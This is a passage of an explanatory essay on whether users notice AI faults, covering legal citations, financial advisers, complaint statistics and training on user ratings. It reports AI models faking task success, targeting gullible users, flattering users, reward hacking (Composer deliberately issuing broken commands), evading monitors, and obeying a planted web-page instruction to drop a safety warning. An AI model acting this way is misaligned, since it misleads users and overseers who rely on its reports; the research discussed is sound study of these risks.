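Relying on opponents to find errors wastes effort when the author could have caught them in minutes. Liu and colleagues cite rulings in which judges complain that the work falls on opposing lawyers, court clerks and themselves. They also cite lawyers who blamed a lack of time for not checking.

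A lawyer who doesn't look up a citation is no more likely than a client to detect an invented one, unless it sounds wrong. The lawyer's signature may even make matters worse, because colleagues trust it, as the junior barrister in the extradition appeal seems to have done. Legal training makes a citation easy to check, but the lawyer still has to check it, and the same is true of programmers and AI-written code.

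Checking that a case exists is also not enough, because the case may not support the argument. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not appear in the cases he had cited. His correction to the court removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

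Software can now do the first step. Liu and colleagues built a GPT-5 agent that searched legal databases, and tested it on 1,300 passages, many containing errors they had planted. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that it caught every non-existent case but only about half of the wrong page references. Overall it found 84.4% of the errors, but its other scores imply that only about four in ten of its warnings matched a planted error. Some of the rest were genuine mistakes by the original lawyers. A newer model would probably do better, and a few false alarms are a minor drawback for a lawyer who would otherwise check nothing.

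### Good and bad AI financial advisers

In finance, users may prefer the worse adviser. For *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people at a university who were interested in investment, and got usable data from 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as one who wanted steady income from well-established companies. An AI adviser built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B interviewed them about their preferences, then discussed four companies' shares with them, one at a time. Participants then ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in each.

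A financial expert had already scored the shares for each investor, so the researchers could measure how closely a participant's ranking matched the expert's. On this measure, 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. A participant who put the expert's third choice first and kept the others in order would get 0.4.

Each participant tried two advisers. One group compared an adviser that ignored the interview with one that used it. The other group compared two advisers that both used the interview, one with a conscientious manner and one with an extroverted manner.

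| Adviser | Match with the expert's ranking | Overall satisfaction, out of 7 | Willing to use it, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the interview | 0.11 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Used the interview | 0.31 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Used it, conscientious manner | 0.26 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Used it, extroverted manner | 0.12 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

The first group rated the two advisers almost the same. Only one of the seven questions, on whether the adviser provided the financial knowledge participants needed, showed a clear difference. Yet the advisers had very different effects. Participants using the adviser that drew on the interview reached a match of 0.48 when the interview had captured more than half of the investor's preferences, but −0.23 when it had not. In the second case, they would have done better with the adviser that knew nothing about them.

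The second group was clearly more willing to use the extroverted adviser, although its advice seems to have been worse. The gap in quality (0.26 against 0.12) is uncertain with so few participants. But a developer who had only the ratings would have chosen the extroverted adviser.

Some of the trouble began with users who confused growth shares with value shares. The advisers also sometimes recorded preferences that participants had not expressed. For the investor who liked risk, the advisers captured 53% of the preferences on average, compared with 50% for guessing and 89% for a human expert. Participants who didn't know what a value share was couldn't notice when an adviser misunderstood whether they wanted one.

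The participants weren't investing their own money, and the model was weak even for 2024. Current models give better advice. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that their recommendations broadly agree with life-cycle theory, the standard account of how a household should save and spend over a lifetime. But the advice also depended on what people asked, and varied with their financial literacy and experience of AI. According to the paper, this will probably limit the advice people receive even as models improve.

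Newer work also suggests that ratings of financial advice partly reflect who people think wrote it. In an experiment reported in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated AI advice higher for overall quality and for fit to the situation when the researchers falsely attributed it to another source. The increase was modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

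### Why returns teach slowly

The saver can't reliably judge advice from a year or two of results. Suppose good advice earns her 1 percentage point a year more, on average, than a fund that follows the whole market. Chance moves her result above or below that average by about 5 points in a typical year (the standard deviation), so she might finish one year 6 points ahead of the fund and the next 4 points behind.

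Averaging over more years reduces the effect of luck, but slowly. After *n* years, the uncertainty in her average, known as the standard error, is 5 divided by the square root of *n*. A common rule of thumb is to take a gap seriously once it is twice the standard error. For a gap of 1 point, the number of years she needs is therefore:

(2 × 5 ÷ 1)² = 100

| Years | Standard error, in points | Chance that good advice is ahead of the fund so far |
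|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 58% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 74% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 98% |

The last column assumes that luck follows a bell curve and that the years are independent. After ten years, about a quarter of savers with good advice would be behind the fund, while half of those with worthless advice, which has the same ups and downs but no average gain over the fund, would be ahead of it. After 100 years, a saver with good advice would still have only a 50% chance of seeing a gap as large as two standard errors.

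Comparing two advisers takes even longer. If each adviser's results vary independently by 5 points a year, the difference between them varies by about 7, and the saver needs 200 years to tell them apart. She can detect very bad advice sooner. If it costs her 5 points a year, the same formula gives four years.

A developer with many customers learns little more from their results than from one person's if they all receive the same tip, because they hold the same investments, which rise and fall together. If 100 savers had independent luck, one year of their results would provide as much evidence as a century of one saver's. The developer would also need to know who had followed the advice.

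Savers' corrections may be as poor a guide to the quality of AI advice as the Nairobi clinicians' ignored alerts were. *AI Financial Advice* cites early evidence from an AI-powered investment adviser whose clients acted on its recommendations. Clients who intervened more had worse returns for the risk they took, though they may have been worse investors to begin with.

### Financial errors that show quickly

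A saver can spot some financial mistakes without measuring returns. A fee of 1% a year costs her as much as the good advice in the example earns her, but she can find the fee on her statement. On savings of £20,000, it is £200 a year. If a chatbot told her the fund was free, she can complain the same day and quote the figure.

A client can easily check a tax rule if she looks it up. Suppose a chatbot tells her that she can pay £25,000 a year into a tax-free account whose limit is £20,000. An accountant would probably notice the error at once. The client can find the limit on the tax authority's website, or the bank may refuse the payment. Otherwise, she may get a letter from the tax authority a year or two later stating the rule she broke. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that she can withdraw her money at any time, she will find out when she first tries, which may be when she needs it.

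Errors of judgement are much harder to see. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) cites research finding that models' recommendations broadly followed established financial principles but were less reliable on subtler matters that depend on a household's circumstances. For example, a chatbot might advise a retired couple to keep nearly all their savings in shares, which may be far too risky if they need the money soon, but they will have no reason to complain while the market rises.

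## User reports as an alarm for faults

Even if people like the retired couple never complain, a few of a popular assistant's many other users may notice a fault and report it. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of how many users the assistant needs before those few reports stand out from ordinary complaints.

### How much use it takes

Suppose an update to a company's assistant introduces a fault. Let *q* be the share of sessions with the fault, *d* the detection rate, *r* the share of noticed faults that users report, and *b* the share of sessions that draw a complaint for any other reason.

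In *N* sessions, the fault adds *Nqdr* complaints. The company would have received about *Nb* complaints anyway, but that number varies by chance, typically by about its square root (the standard deviation). If 10,000 complaints are normal, 9,900 or 10,100 should surprise nobody. A company that watches many such counts will often see one of them two standard deviations from normal, so suppose it investigates only at three. The extra complaints reach that level when:

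*Nqdr* = 3√(*Nb*)

Solving for *N* gives:

*N* = 9*b* ÷ (*qdr*)²

The table uses invented figures. The fault occurs in 2% of sessions, users report 5% of the faults they notice, and they complain in 1% of sessions regardless of the fault.

| Detection rate | Sessions needed | Ordinary complaints | Extra complaints | Sessions with the fault by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360,000 | 3,600 | 180 | 7,200 |
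| 10% | 9 million | 90,000 | 900 | 180,000 |
| 1% | 900 million | 9 million | 9,000 | 18 million |

The number of sessions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the detection rate, so a rate 50 times lower requires 2,500 times as many sessions. The detection rates in the first two rows are close to those in the experiments, where programmers recognised roughly half to 60% of wrong programs and answers, and lay readers recognised at most 13% of low-accuracy medical answers. According to *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), 43 million people in the United States ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month. If each of them had one session a month with the same chatbot, it would take 21 months to reach 900 million sessions.

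Suppose that 10 million sessions pass with the usual 100,000 or so complaints. With a detection rate of 50%, the fault would have added 5,000 complaints, about 16 standard deviations, so the company can be confident that it has no such fault. With a detection rate of 1%, the fault would have added 100, a third of a standard deviation, and the company would see much the same number with or without it. The lack of extra complaints from lay users is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is safe.

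### When ordinary complaints aren't steady

The calculation works only if the company knows *b* and *b* stays the same. At a detection rate of 1%, the fault raises the complaint rate from 1% to 1.001%. A price rise or a critical news story could easily change it by more than that, and collecting more sessions would not help. Regulators who count reports of drug side effects have the same problem. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists media attention, new legal requirements and how new a drug is among the things that can change how much people report, and says researchers can't separate their effects.

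In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that these complaints looked like normal variation at first. The Claude Code complaints in 2026 also looked like normal variation at first. Complaints about a fault present since launch, like the special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are already part of *b*.

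Users must also complain independently of one another. If complaints come in groups of ten, from people who heard about the problem together, chance variation is about three times larger, and the company needs ten times as many sessions to detect the same fault. But publicity can also help, because people who have read about a fault start looking for it.

Users also notice some faults more often than others, and they may notice the worst ones least. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about ways an agent can mishandle a task. The failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. The study collected these opinions and did not measure detection rates, but participants who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than those who had only imagined it.

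A company can detect a fault from fewer sessions if its staff sort complaints by subject instead of only counting them. If only a tenth of ordinary complaints resemble reports of the fault, it needs a tenth as many sessions. If even one user sends steps that reproduce the fault, the company needs no statistics. Both methods require users to describe what went wrong, which patients often can't do.

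### How rarely people report side effects

A 5% reporting rate for faults that could kill people would be close to the estimated rate for drug side effects. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the manufacturer or a regulator, but *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that people report only 5% to 10% of side effects.

Such estimates combine *d* and *r*, because nobody reports a rash that they never connected with a drug. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes off in sheets, is a better guide to *r* alone, since it is hard to overlook and drugs are its usual cause. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study that counted 674 cases over six years and found that the national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them. An Australian hospital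 did much better, with reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs, so the rate depends heavily on where the reaction happens and who is responsible for reporting it.

A chatbot's feedback button takes less effort than a regulator's form, which should raise the reporting rate *r* but may also raise *b*. In Europe's database, the increase in reports after a 2012 change in the law seems to have come mainly from people outside the health professions reporting reactions that were not serious. The formula squares *r*, so the company would need 25 times as many sessions if users reported 1% of the faults they noticed instead of 5%.

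### Do informed buyers protect the rest?

If enough experts use the same assistant, lay users may not need to notice its faults themselves. Economists have made a similar argument about shopping since *Bargains and Ripoffs* (Salop and Stiglitz, 1977) described a market with two kinds of buyer. In Varian's summary in *A Model of Sales* (1980), informed buyers know all the prices and always go to a cheap shop, while uninformed buyers know nothing about the prices.

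Armstrong (2015), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, sets out Varian's own version of the model. Suppose two shops sell the same article, which costs them nothing to supply and is worth £1 to every buyer. If nobody compares prices, both shops charge £1. If a tenth of buyers compare, the model implies that the others pay about 90p on average, and if half compare, the others pay about 55p. The others pay less because a shop that wants the informed buyers has to lower its price for everyone. *Intervening in Markets*, a 1979 law-review article, applied the economics of information to contracts and argued that the objections to enforcing contracts made by poorly informed consumers are generally unjustified in competitive markets.

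Coding assistants fit this argument fairly well. Professional programmers and the florist with her ordering app can use the same agent, so a programmer's complaint that leads to a better model can help her too. But it helps her only if programmers run into the faults that affect her, and they may never try the same things she does.

Informed buyers do not always help the others, and Armstrong also describes markets in which they get lower prices at the expense of uninformed buyers. In Britain in 2006, about 30% of the revenue from current accounts came from charges, mainly for unauthorised overdrafts, which about three-quarters of customers never incurred. Those customers got cheap banking and had little reason to want the charges limited. Expert users of an assistant can likewise want something that is bad for lay users. If a doctor complains that a chatbot keeps telling her to see a doctor,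 the company may remove that advice for everyone, including patients.

Armstrong notes that the link between informed and uninformed buyers weakens if sellers can recognise the informed ones and offer them different terms. Johnson and Rehavi's *Physicians Treating Physicians* (2016), a study of hospital births in California and Texas, provides an example. Physician mothers were 7% to 9% less likely to have a caesarean than other highly educated mothers, and they and their babies had fewer health problems. Other mothers had more caesareans in hospitals that earned more from the operation, while physicians had the same risk-adjusted rate whether or not the hospital had that incentive. Physicians may differ from other mothers in ways the data don't show, but the pattern suggests that their knowledge protected them and not other patients.

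A layperson's guess at the cause of a fault can make the outcome worse. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, loosened the memory modules in working laptops and sent the laptops to 119 German repair shops. Any shop could fix the problem by pushing the modules back into place. Customers who offered no diagnosis paid €38 on average. Those who correctly suggested a memory problem paid €45, which was not reliably different. Those who wrongly suggested a fault in the main circuit board paid €85, or €67 if one bill of €450 is excluded. Both guesses came from the same web page, and the customers had no way to tell which was right.

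In the second part of that experiment, shops with better online ratings charged less for the same repair, although reviewers mostly wrote about friendliness and whether the repair worked. Buyers who can't judge a service may still leave useful information about it, because a shop that treats them well in ways they can see may also be more honest about what they can't check. This held only for reviews that the rating site Yelp considered reliable. When ratings were based on the other reviews, better-rated shops charged more.

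### Do assistants answer experts differently?

A chatbot can treat experts differently because people often reveal their expertise in their questions. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, gave models the same medical cases phrased as questions from a patient and from a physician. The patient versions got the right advice 13.1 percentage points less often on steps that safety training tends to make models withhold. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) describes the example behind the benchmark, in which a psychiatrist received detailed guidance on safely reducing a dose and a patient with the same problem received a general referral. A psychiatrist who tested the chatbot would have had no fault to report, and the patient might not have known that better guidance existed.

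*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) compared the mental-health advice that chatbots gave to clinicians, caregivers and patients. Claude Fable 5 told clinicians to consult a professional 54 percentage points less often than it told lay readers, and for GPT-5.5 the gap was 29.5 points. The difference is sensible because clinicians are professionals themselves, but it means that clinicians who find nothing wrong with a chatbot's referrals have not seen the ones patients get.

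Experts sometimes get worse answers than novices. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) put questions about quitting smoking to six models, each time with a sentence about the supposed user. Five of the six gave self-described experts fewer basic facts than novices. Claude Sonnet gave novices an average of 4.17 of seven kinds of fact and experts 2.74. The supposed users also differed in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not be the cause. Either way, a pharmacist who describes herself as one when checking a chatbot's advice sees a different answer from the one her customers receive.

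Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, found that users' remembered preferences affected what models left out more than their remembered expertise did. The study tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, changing only what the assistant remembered about the user. With neutral memories, the models left out a critical item in 4% to 16% of answers. A note that the user worked in the relevant profession changed this rate by one to six percentage points. A note saying "Prefers short, simple answers" raised it to 12% to 64%, and most of the answers that left out a critical item gave no sign that anything was missing.

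In one case, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a petrol generator out of the rain. With neutral memories, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite warned at once about carbon monoxide. After it summarised a web page containing a planted instruction to remember that the user wanted no warnings, it replied, "Under an eave or awning." The user can't report a missing warning without knowing that there should have been one. An expert who asks for full answers would see the warning and conclude that the assistant is safe.

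Whether a fault is caught depends on the user as well as on what the model writes. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), users' initial trust hardly changed how often models lied, but it strongly affected whether users detected the lies.

Training could also teach a model to single out people who are easy to please. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on approval from simulated users who were discussing harmful habits with it. When only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and to give the others proper advice. The researchers had written the gullibility into the users' descriptions, so this shows only that it can happen. But if a company trained a model this way, the 98% who got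 good advice would have seen no fault to report.

### What can replace missing expert users

Developers can measure the detection rate directly by giving volunteers some answers known to be wrong and counting how many people object. If half of 100 volunteers object, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Low rates take more people to measure. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 will object. The developer could not then rule out a rate of 3%, at which only a ninth as many sessions would be needed. A panel of 3,000 people paid £5 each (an invented price) would cost £15,000 and place a 1% rate roughly between 0.6% and 1.4%.

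This shows the developer how much weight to give a lack of user reports, but it doesn't find real faults. Researchers also can't ethically give wrong advice to someone who is ill and may act on it, so volunteers have to imagine an illness. People who know they are in a study may read more carefully than usual.

Developers can also test a model on tasks designed to trigger the fault, which helps estimate how often it occurs. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small coding agent tasks that it could not honestly complete and recorded whether it hid its failure. The agent never did so in 36 runs, but that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 8%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs with no hidden failures. Newer models may also recognise such tasks as tests and behave better on them.

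Expert audits of real conversations are far more efficient than waiting for complaints. If a fault occurs in 2% of conversations and a doctor recognises it every time, reviewing a random sample of 149 gives a 95% chance of finding it at least once. At ten minutes a conversation and £100 an hour, which are also invented figures, the review costs about £2,500. The doctor also sees the answers patients get, which she would not if she asked the questions herself.

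Audits become expensive when faults are rare. Auditing for a fault in one conversation in 100,000 requires a sample of about 300,000 conversations and costs £5 million. Doctors also disagree, as the reviewers in Nairobi did, and they can judge only what the patient typed. *Anthropic*, Willison's blog post about the 2025 bugs, quotes the company's explanation that its privacy rules restrict when engineers can see conversations, particularly ones that users have not submitted as feedback. A sample of submitted conversations would leave out the people who noticed nothing.

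Following up on what happened to users can reveal faults that neither the user nor an auditor could see in the AI's text. Drug researchers already do this. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the eye-drop side effects that people had reported on their own with those found in a study that actively looked for them.

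But outcomes take a long time to appear and depend mostly on luck, as they do for the saver. Suppose a chatbot misses a serious illness it should have caught in 1% of its users, and a faulty version does so in 1.2%. To detect that difference at three standard deviations, the company would need outcomes for about 49,000 users of each version. If 60% of users didn't answer the phone, as happened in Nairobi, it would have to call about 122,000 for each version. Users would also have to agree to give the company their phone number and later tell it about their health.

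Automated monitoring costs least per conversation, because a model can read millions of them. It works best when the answer can be checked against something else. Hasan and Biswas, cited by Yang and colleagues, recommend tying a coding agent's status reports to records of the commands it ran and the changes it made. A medical conversation includes no comparable record of the patient's body. In *IatroBench*, a model acting as judge found no harmful omission in 86.6% of the cases where a more structured check found one. A list of what a good reply should contain, such as the physicians' criteria in HealthBench, may therefore help a monitor more than a general question about whether the reply is safe.

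When Williams and colleagues used a monitor model to remove problematic conversations from the training data, the trained model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

Monitors and experts work better together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 of a million conversations contain a fault. A monitor that catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations would flag about 10,900 conversations, 900 of them with faults. An expert reading the flagged conversations would find a fault in about one in 12, compared with one in 1,000 in a random sample. But a monitor as weak as the judge in *IatroBench* would catch only 134 of the 1,000 faults. The developer would find out how weak it was only if experts also read some of the conversations it had not flagged.

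## User ratings as a training signal

Developers can use feedback to look for faults, and also to train a model to produce more of what users rated well. Unnoticed faults then do more damage, because a user who misses one and clicks thumbs-up not only fails to warn the developer but also helps train the model to repeat it.

### How clicks and edits become a reward

In reinforcement learning, developers can score a model's replies by user behaviour instead of tests. A developer might count a thumbs-up or an accepted edit as +1 and a thumbs-down or an objection as −1. Most replies get no reaction, so developers often train a second model to predict how users would react, and score every reply with its predictions.

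Meta has tried using user feedback to train the social chatbots it runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe models that predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or leave a written comment. They found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and relied mainly on paid annotators who compared pairs of replies. In the end they used only the predictions of further messages and thumbs-up, and only to select training examples.

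Training can also raise a model's predicted user ratings more than it raises users' actual satisfaction. Version 12 of Meta's chatbot won more than 70% of comparisons judged by a reward model trained on user conversations, but real users engaged with it less than with the version it was meant to replace. Its use of emoji had also risen sharply.

User reactions are noisy partly because they depend on more than whether the user liked the answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copied answer as the joint result of the user liking it and doing something about it. Suppose 60% of readers like a chatbot's explanation of a lease, and 10% of those copy it, while 40% like its draft letter to the landlord, and 20% of those copy it. The explanation gets copied 6% of the time and the letter 8%, so a developer who counted copies would reward the answer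 that fewer people liked.

### When faking scores better than honesty

Suppose a coding agent has failed to fix a bug. It can admit this or fake success. Let *d* be the detection rate, *s* the reward for a fake that the user doesn't detect, *c* the penalty for one that she does, and *h* the reward for an honest admission. On average, faking earns:

(1 − *d*)*s* − *dc*

Faking therefore scores better than honesty when (1 − *d*)*s* − *dc* is greater than *h*, which rearranges to:

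*d* < (*s* − *h*) ÷ (*s* + *c*)

If a thumbs-up counts as 1, a thumbs-down as −1 and an admission as 0, then *s* = 1, *c* = 1 and *h* = 0, and faking scores higher on average than an admission whenever users detect less than 50% of fakes. If a detected fake scores −3, the threshold falls to 25%.

The developer chooses the penalty, and the table shows how large it would have to be. The detection rates come from experiments described in earlier sections, except for the one in the last row, which is invented. The experiments measured how often people recognised wrong answers or programs, which is only a stand-in for how often they would recognise a fake.

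| Who judges the output | Detection rate | Penalty needed if an admission earns 0 | Penalty needed if an admission earns −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with programming experience, reading ChatGPT's answers | 61% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Students testing programs from a model trained to pass simple tests | 52% | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Lay readers of low-accuracy medical answers | 13% at most | 6.7 or more | 10.5 or more |
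| Lay users who almost never notice | 1% | 99 | 149 |

When programmers are the judges, an ordinary thumbs-down for a detected fake is just about enough to make honesty rate better than faking, provided they don't also mark down honest admissions of failure. But a programmer who wanted her bug fixed may well click thumbs-down on "I couldn't fix this". If users rate an admission as harshly as a detected fake, faking gets a better average rating unless they catch every fake.

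A developer could set the penalty at 99 for lay users, but if one patient in a hundred wrongly called a sound answer fake, the penalty would cancel the rewards from the other 99. Large penalties also discourage honest attempts. If the penalty is 3, the user always notices failure and giving up is worth 0, a model should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above 75%.

Collecting ratings from more users doesn't help here. In the calculation for complaints, a large number of sessions could make up for a low detection rate. But if users can't recognise a fake, a million ratings only give a more precise estimate of how much higher it scores.

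### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses a single detection rate, but some users catch more fakes than others, and an agent may be able to tell them apart. Suppose half of an agent's users catch every fake and the other half catch none. The average detection rate is 50%, so by the formula a penalty slightly above 1 should be enough to deter faking. But an agent that fakes only for the users who catch nothing never incurs the penalty, however large it is.

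Training can also lower the detection rate, which fell from about 70% to 52% among the students in Wen and colleagues' study. If the threshold had been 60%, honesty would have earned more reward than faking at the start of training, but less by the end.

A model's developer can only use reactions that arrive before the next round of training. The travel company's programmer may learn from a customer in June that the function she accepted in March was fake, but by then her acceptance has already counted as a success. Similarly, a patient whose illness comes to light weeks later counts in training as having noticed no problem.

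Users who notice a fake may also leave without rating it. If they are a third as likely to rate the answer as satisfied users, a penalty of 3 works like a penalty of 1, and the threshold goes back up from 25% to 50%.

The formula is too pessimistic in two respects. First, it covers only tasks that the model can't do. Real success earns *s* with no risk of a penalty for faking, so a more capable model has less reason to fake. Second, training can't reinforce a behaviour that never occurs, so a model that starts out honest may stay honest for some time, even when faking would score better.

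### Models trained on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested something close to this formula in 2024 with a booking assistant, a small version of Meta's Llama 3. The assistant tried to buy a ticket with a tool, and the tool failed. Another model played the user, who could not see the tool's output and so could not catch a lie during the conversation. This simulated user tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned the error.

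After each round of ratings, the researchers trained the assistant towards the replies that had scored well, and within a few rounds it had learned to deceive users. It falsely told them that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Sometimes it carried on and asked for more details.

When a monitor model filtered out harmful conversations, the assistant stopped claiming false successes but kept steering people away from booking, which the monitor was worse at recognising as a problem. In the formula, the filter added a penalty for easily detected fakes, and training shifted to fakes that were harder to detect.

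The same training produced the model described earlier that encouraged harmful habits only in the 2% of users who rewarded it. The model still targeted those users when their descriptions did not call them gullible. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely changed. Adding ordinary safety training improved the scores but hardly reduced the harmful advice. A company relying on its user ratings and these tests would have concluded that its users were satisfied and the model was safe.

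The experiments used simulated users, whose bad judgement was much more consistent than real people's. Williams and colleagues' more general point probably holds for real users, though. A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will score its reply, but it can learn a good deal about a user from the conversation, including what will please them.

### How people rate flattering answers

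Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured whether people reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users too much, when it concerns their own behaviour. The researchers first found that 11 models available in 2025 affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

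In three experiments, 2,405 people took part. In two of them, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that had been instructed to either endorse or disapprove of their behaviour.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted the model more. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again, in the experiments that compared this. Flattery made them more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. When they wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read the flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read the critical one.

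Even a small preference, such as this 9% difference in ratings, can be enough to shift a model's behaviour if it is consistent, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores higher on average. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the preference for flattery, because the alternative was disapproval. The researchers had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. A tactful reply that raised the other person's point of view might have narrowed the gap.

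The result also exposes the formula's assumption that users penalise what they detect. In Stanford News (2026), Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know that models flatter them. Yet participants often called the flattering chatbot fair or objective. Knowing that chatbots flatter people doesn't seem to help users much in recognising when it happens to them, and some may recognise it and enjoy it anyway. Expertise may not help either, since a programmer discussing a quarrel with her sister has little advantage over anyone else.

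In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, encourage impulsive actions and reinforce their anger and doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated tests gave good results, and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' response and released it. Within three days of the full release, the company began to withdraw the update. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI presented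 its explanation as an early assessment, and because it had changed several things at once, outsiders cannot tell how much the clicks contributed.

### Cursor's training on programmers' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains models on the reactions of its users, who are mostly programmers. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified example in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. An accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 25%. The model therefore learns to show nothing when the programmer's next edit is too hard to predict.

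The training worked. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. But the reward values in the example also fit the formula for faking, with *s* = 0.75, *c* = 0.25 and *h* = 0. If programmers reject a faulty suggestion only when they see the fault, showing it has a positive expected reward unless they catch at least 75% of such faults. This may not matter much for a line of code that the programmer is about to read and run, and Cursor's actual reward is more complicated than the example.

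In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described similar training for Cursor's coding agent, Composer, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They write that Cursor collects users' reactions to the current model, uses them to adjust it, tests the new version and releases it, sometimes every five hours. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies came 10.3% faster.

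One reason to train on real use is that models can behave differently in artificial settings. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says a model sometimes detects that its environment is fake and tries tricks to get a better reward. Real programmers also object when a trick leaves them with broken software. Jackson and colleagues argue that this makes cheating harder to get away with, and that each attempt in effect serves as a bug report for Cursor.

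Cursor describes two ways its coding agent, Composer, learned to avoid losing reward without getting better at its tasks. Composer has to issue commands to read files or run programs, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with a malformed command. Composer learned to issue a broken command on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then did not count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Without a correction, the agent would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed this through its own monitoring and changed the reward.

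In both cases Composer learned to avoid being judged rather than to fool the judge. The formula would predict this if programmers detect most failures, because faking then scores badly and anything that earns 0 is better by comparison. But Cursor could only report the tricks it found. If Composer had learned to write code that looked right and failed months later, the edits would have survived, users would have had no complaint, and both of Cursor's measures would have improved. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of an edit, so later faults have little effect on the reward.

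Rewarding a coding agent for edits that users keep could favour less secure code. In the programming sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users kept more of the agent's lines when vibe coding, but those sessions also introduced more security weaknesses.

*The Verification Horizon* is more optimistic about users. The Qwen Team trained a model on feedback from people who used its coding agents, and reports improvements on five internal benchmarks, one of them by 13.3 percentage points. The team considers user judgements relatively hard to game because they rest on whether the output was useful. That argument is good for a repair the user can run but weaker for a security hole, since insecure code is just as useful until somebody finds the flaw.

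### Two studies of objections in conversation

Ratings and surviving edits are crude signals. A thumbs-down doesn't show what was wrong, but a message objecting to the output often does. Two studies reached different conclusions about how much a developer can gain by training on such messages.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used large public collections of chats with 2023 models. They took answers that users had objected to and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two new versions, one from the original question alone and one that also took account of the objection. A reward model that saw only the question preferred the version based on the objection just 19% of the time. When it also saw the objection, it preferred that version 48% of the time, so even then the feedback brought no advantage.

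They then trained two small models on the new answers. On a set of 80 short questions, training on the objection-based answers gave better scores than training on new answers to randomly chosen questions in three of four comparisons. On longer questions from real users, it gave worse scores in all four, in the worst case scoring 32 against 56. Praise was no better a guide. Many users in one of the collections were trying to get models to break their rules and praised the models that did.

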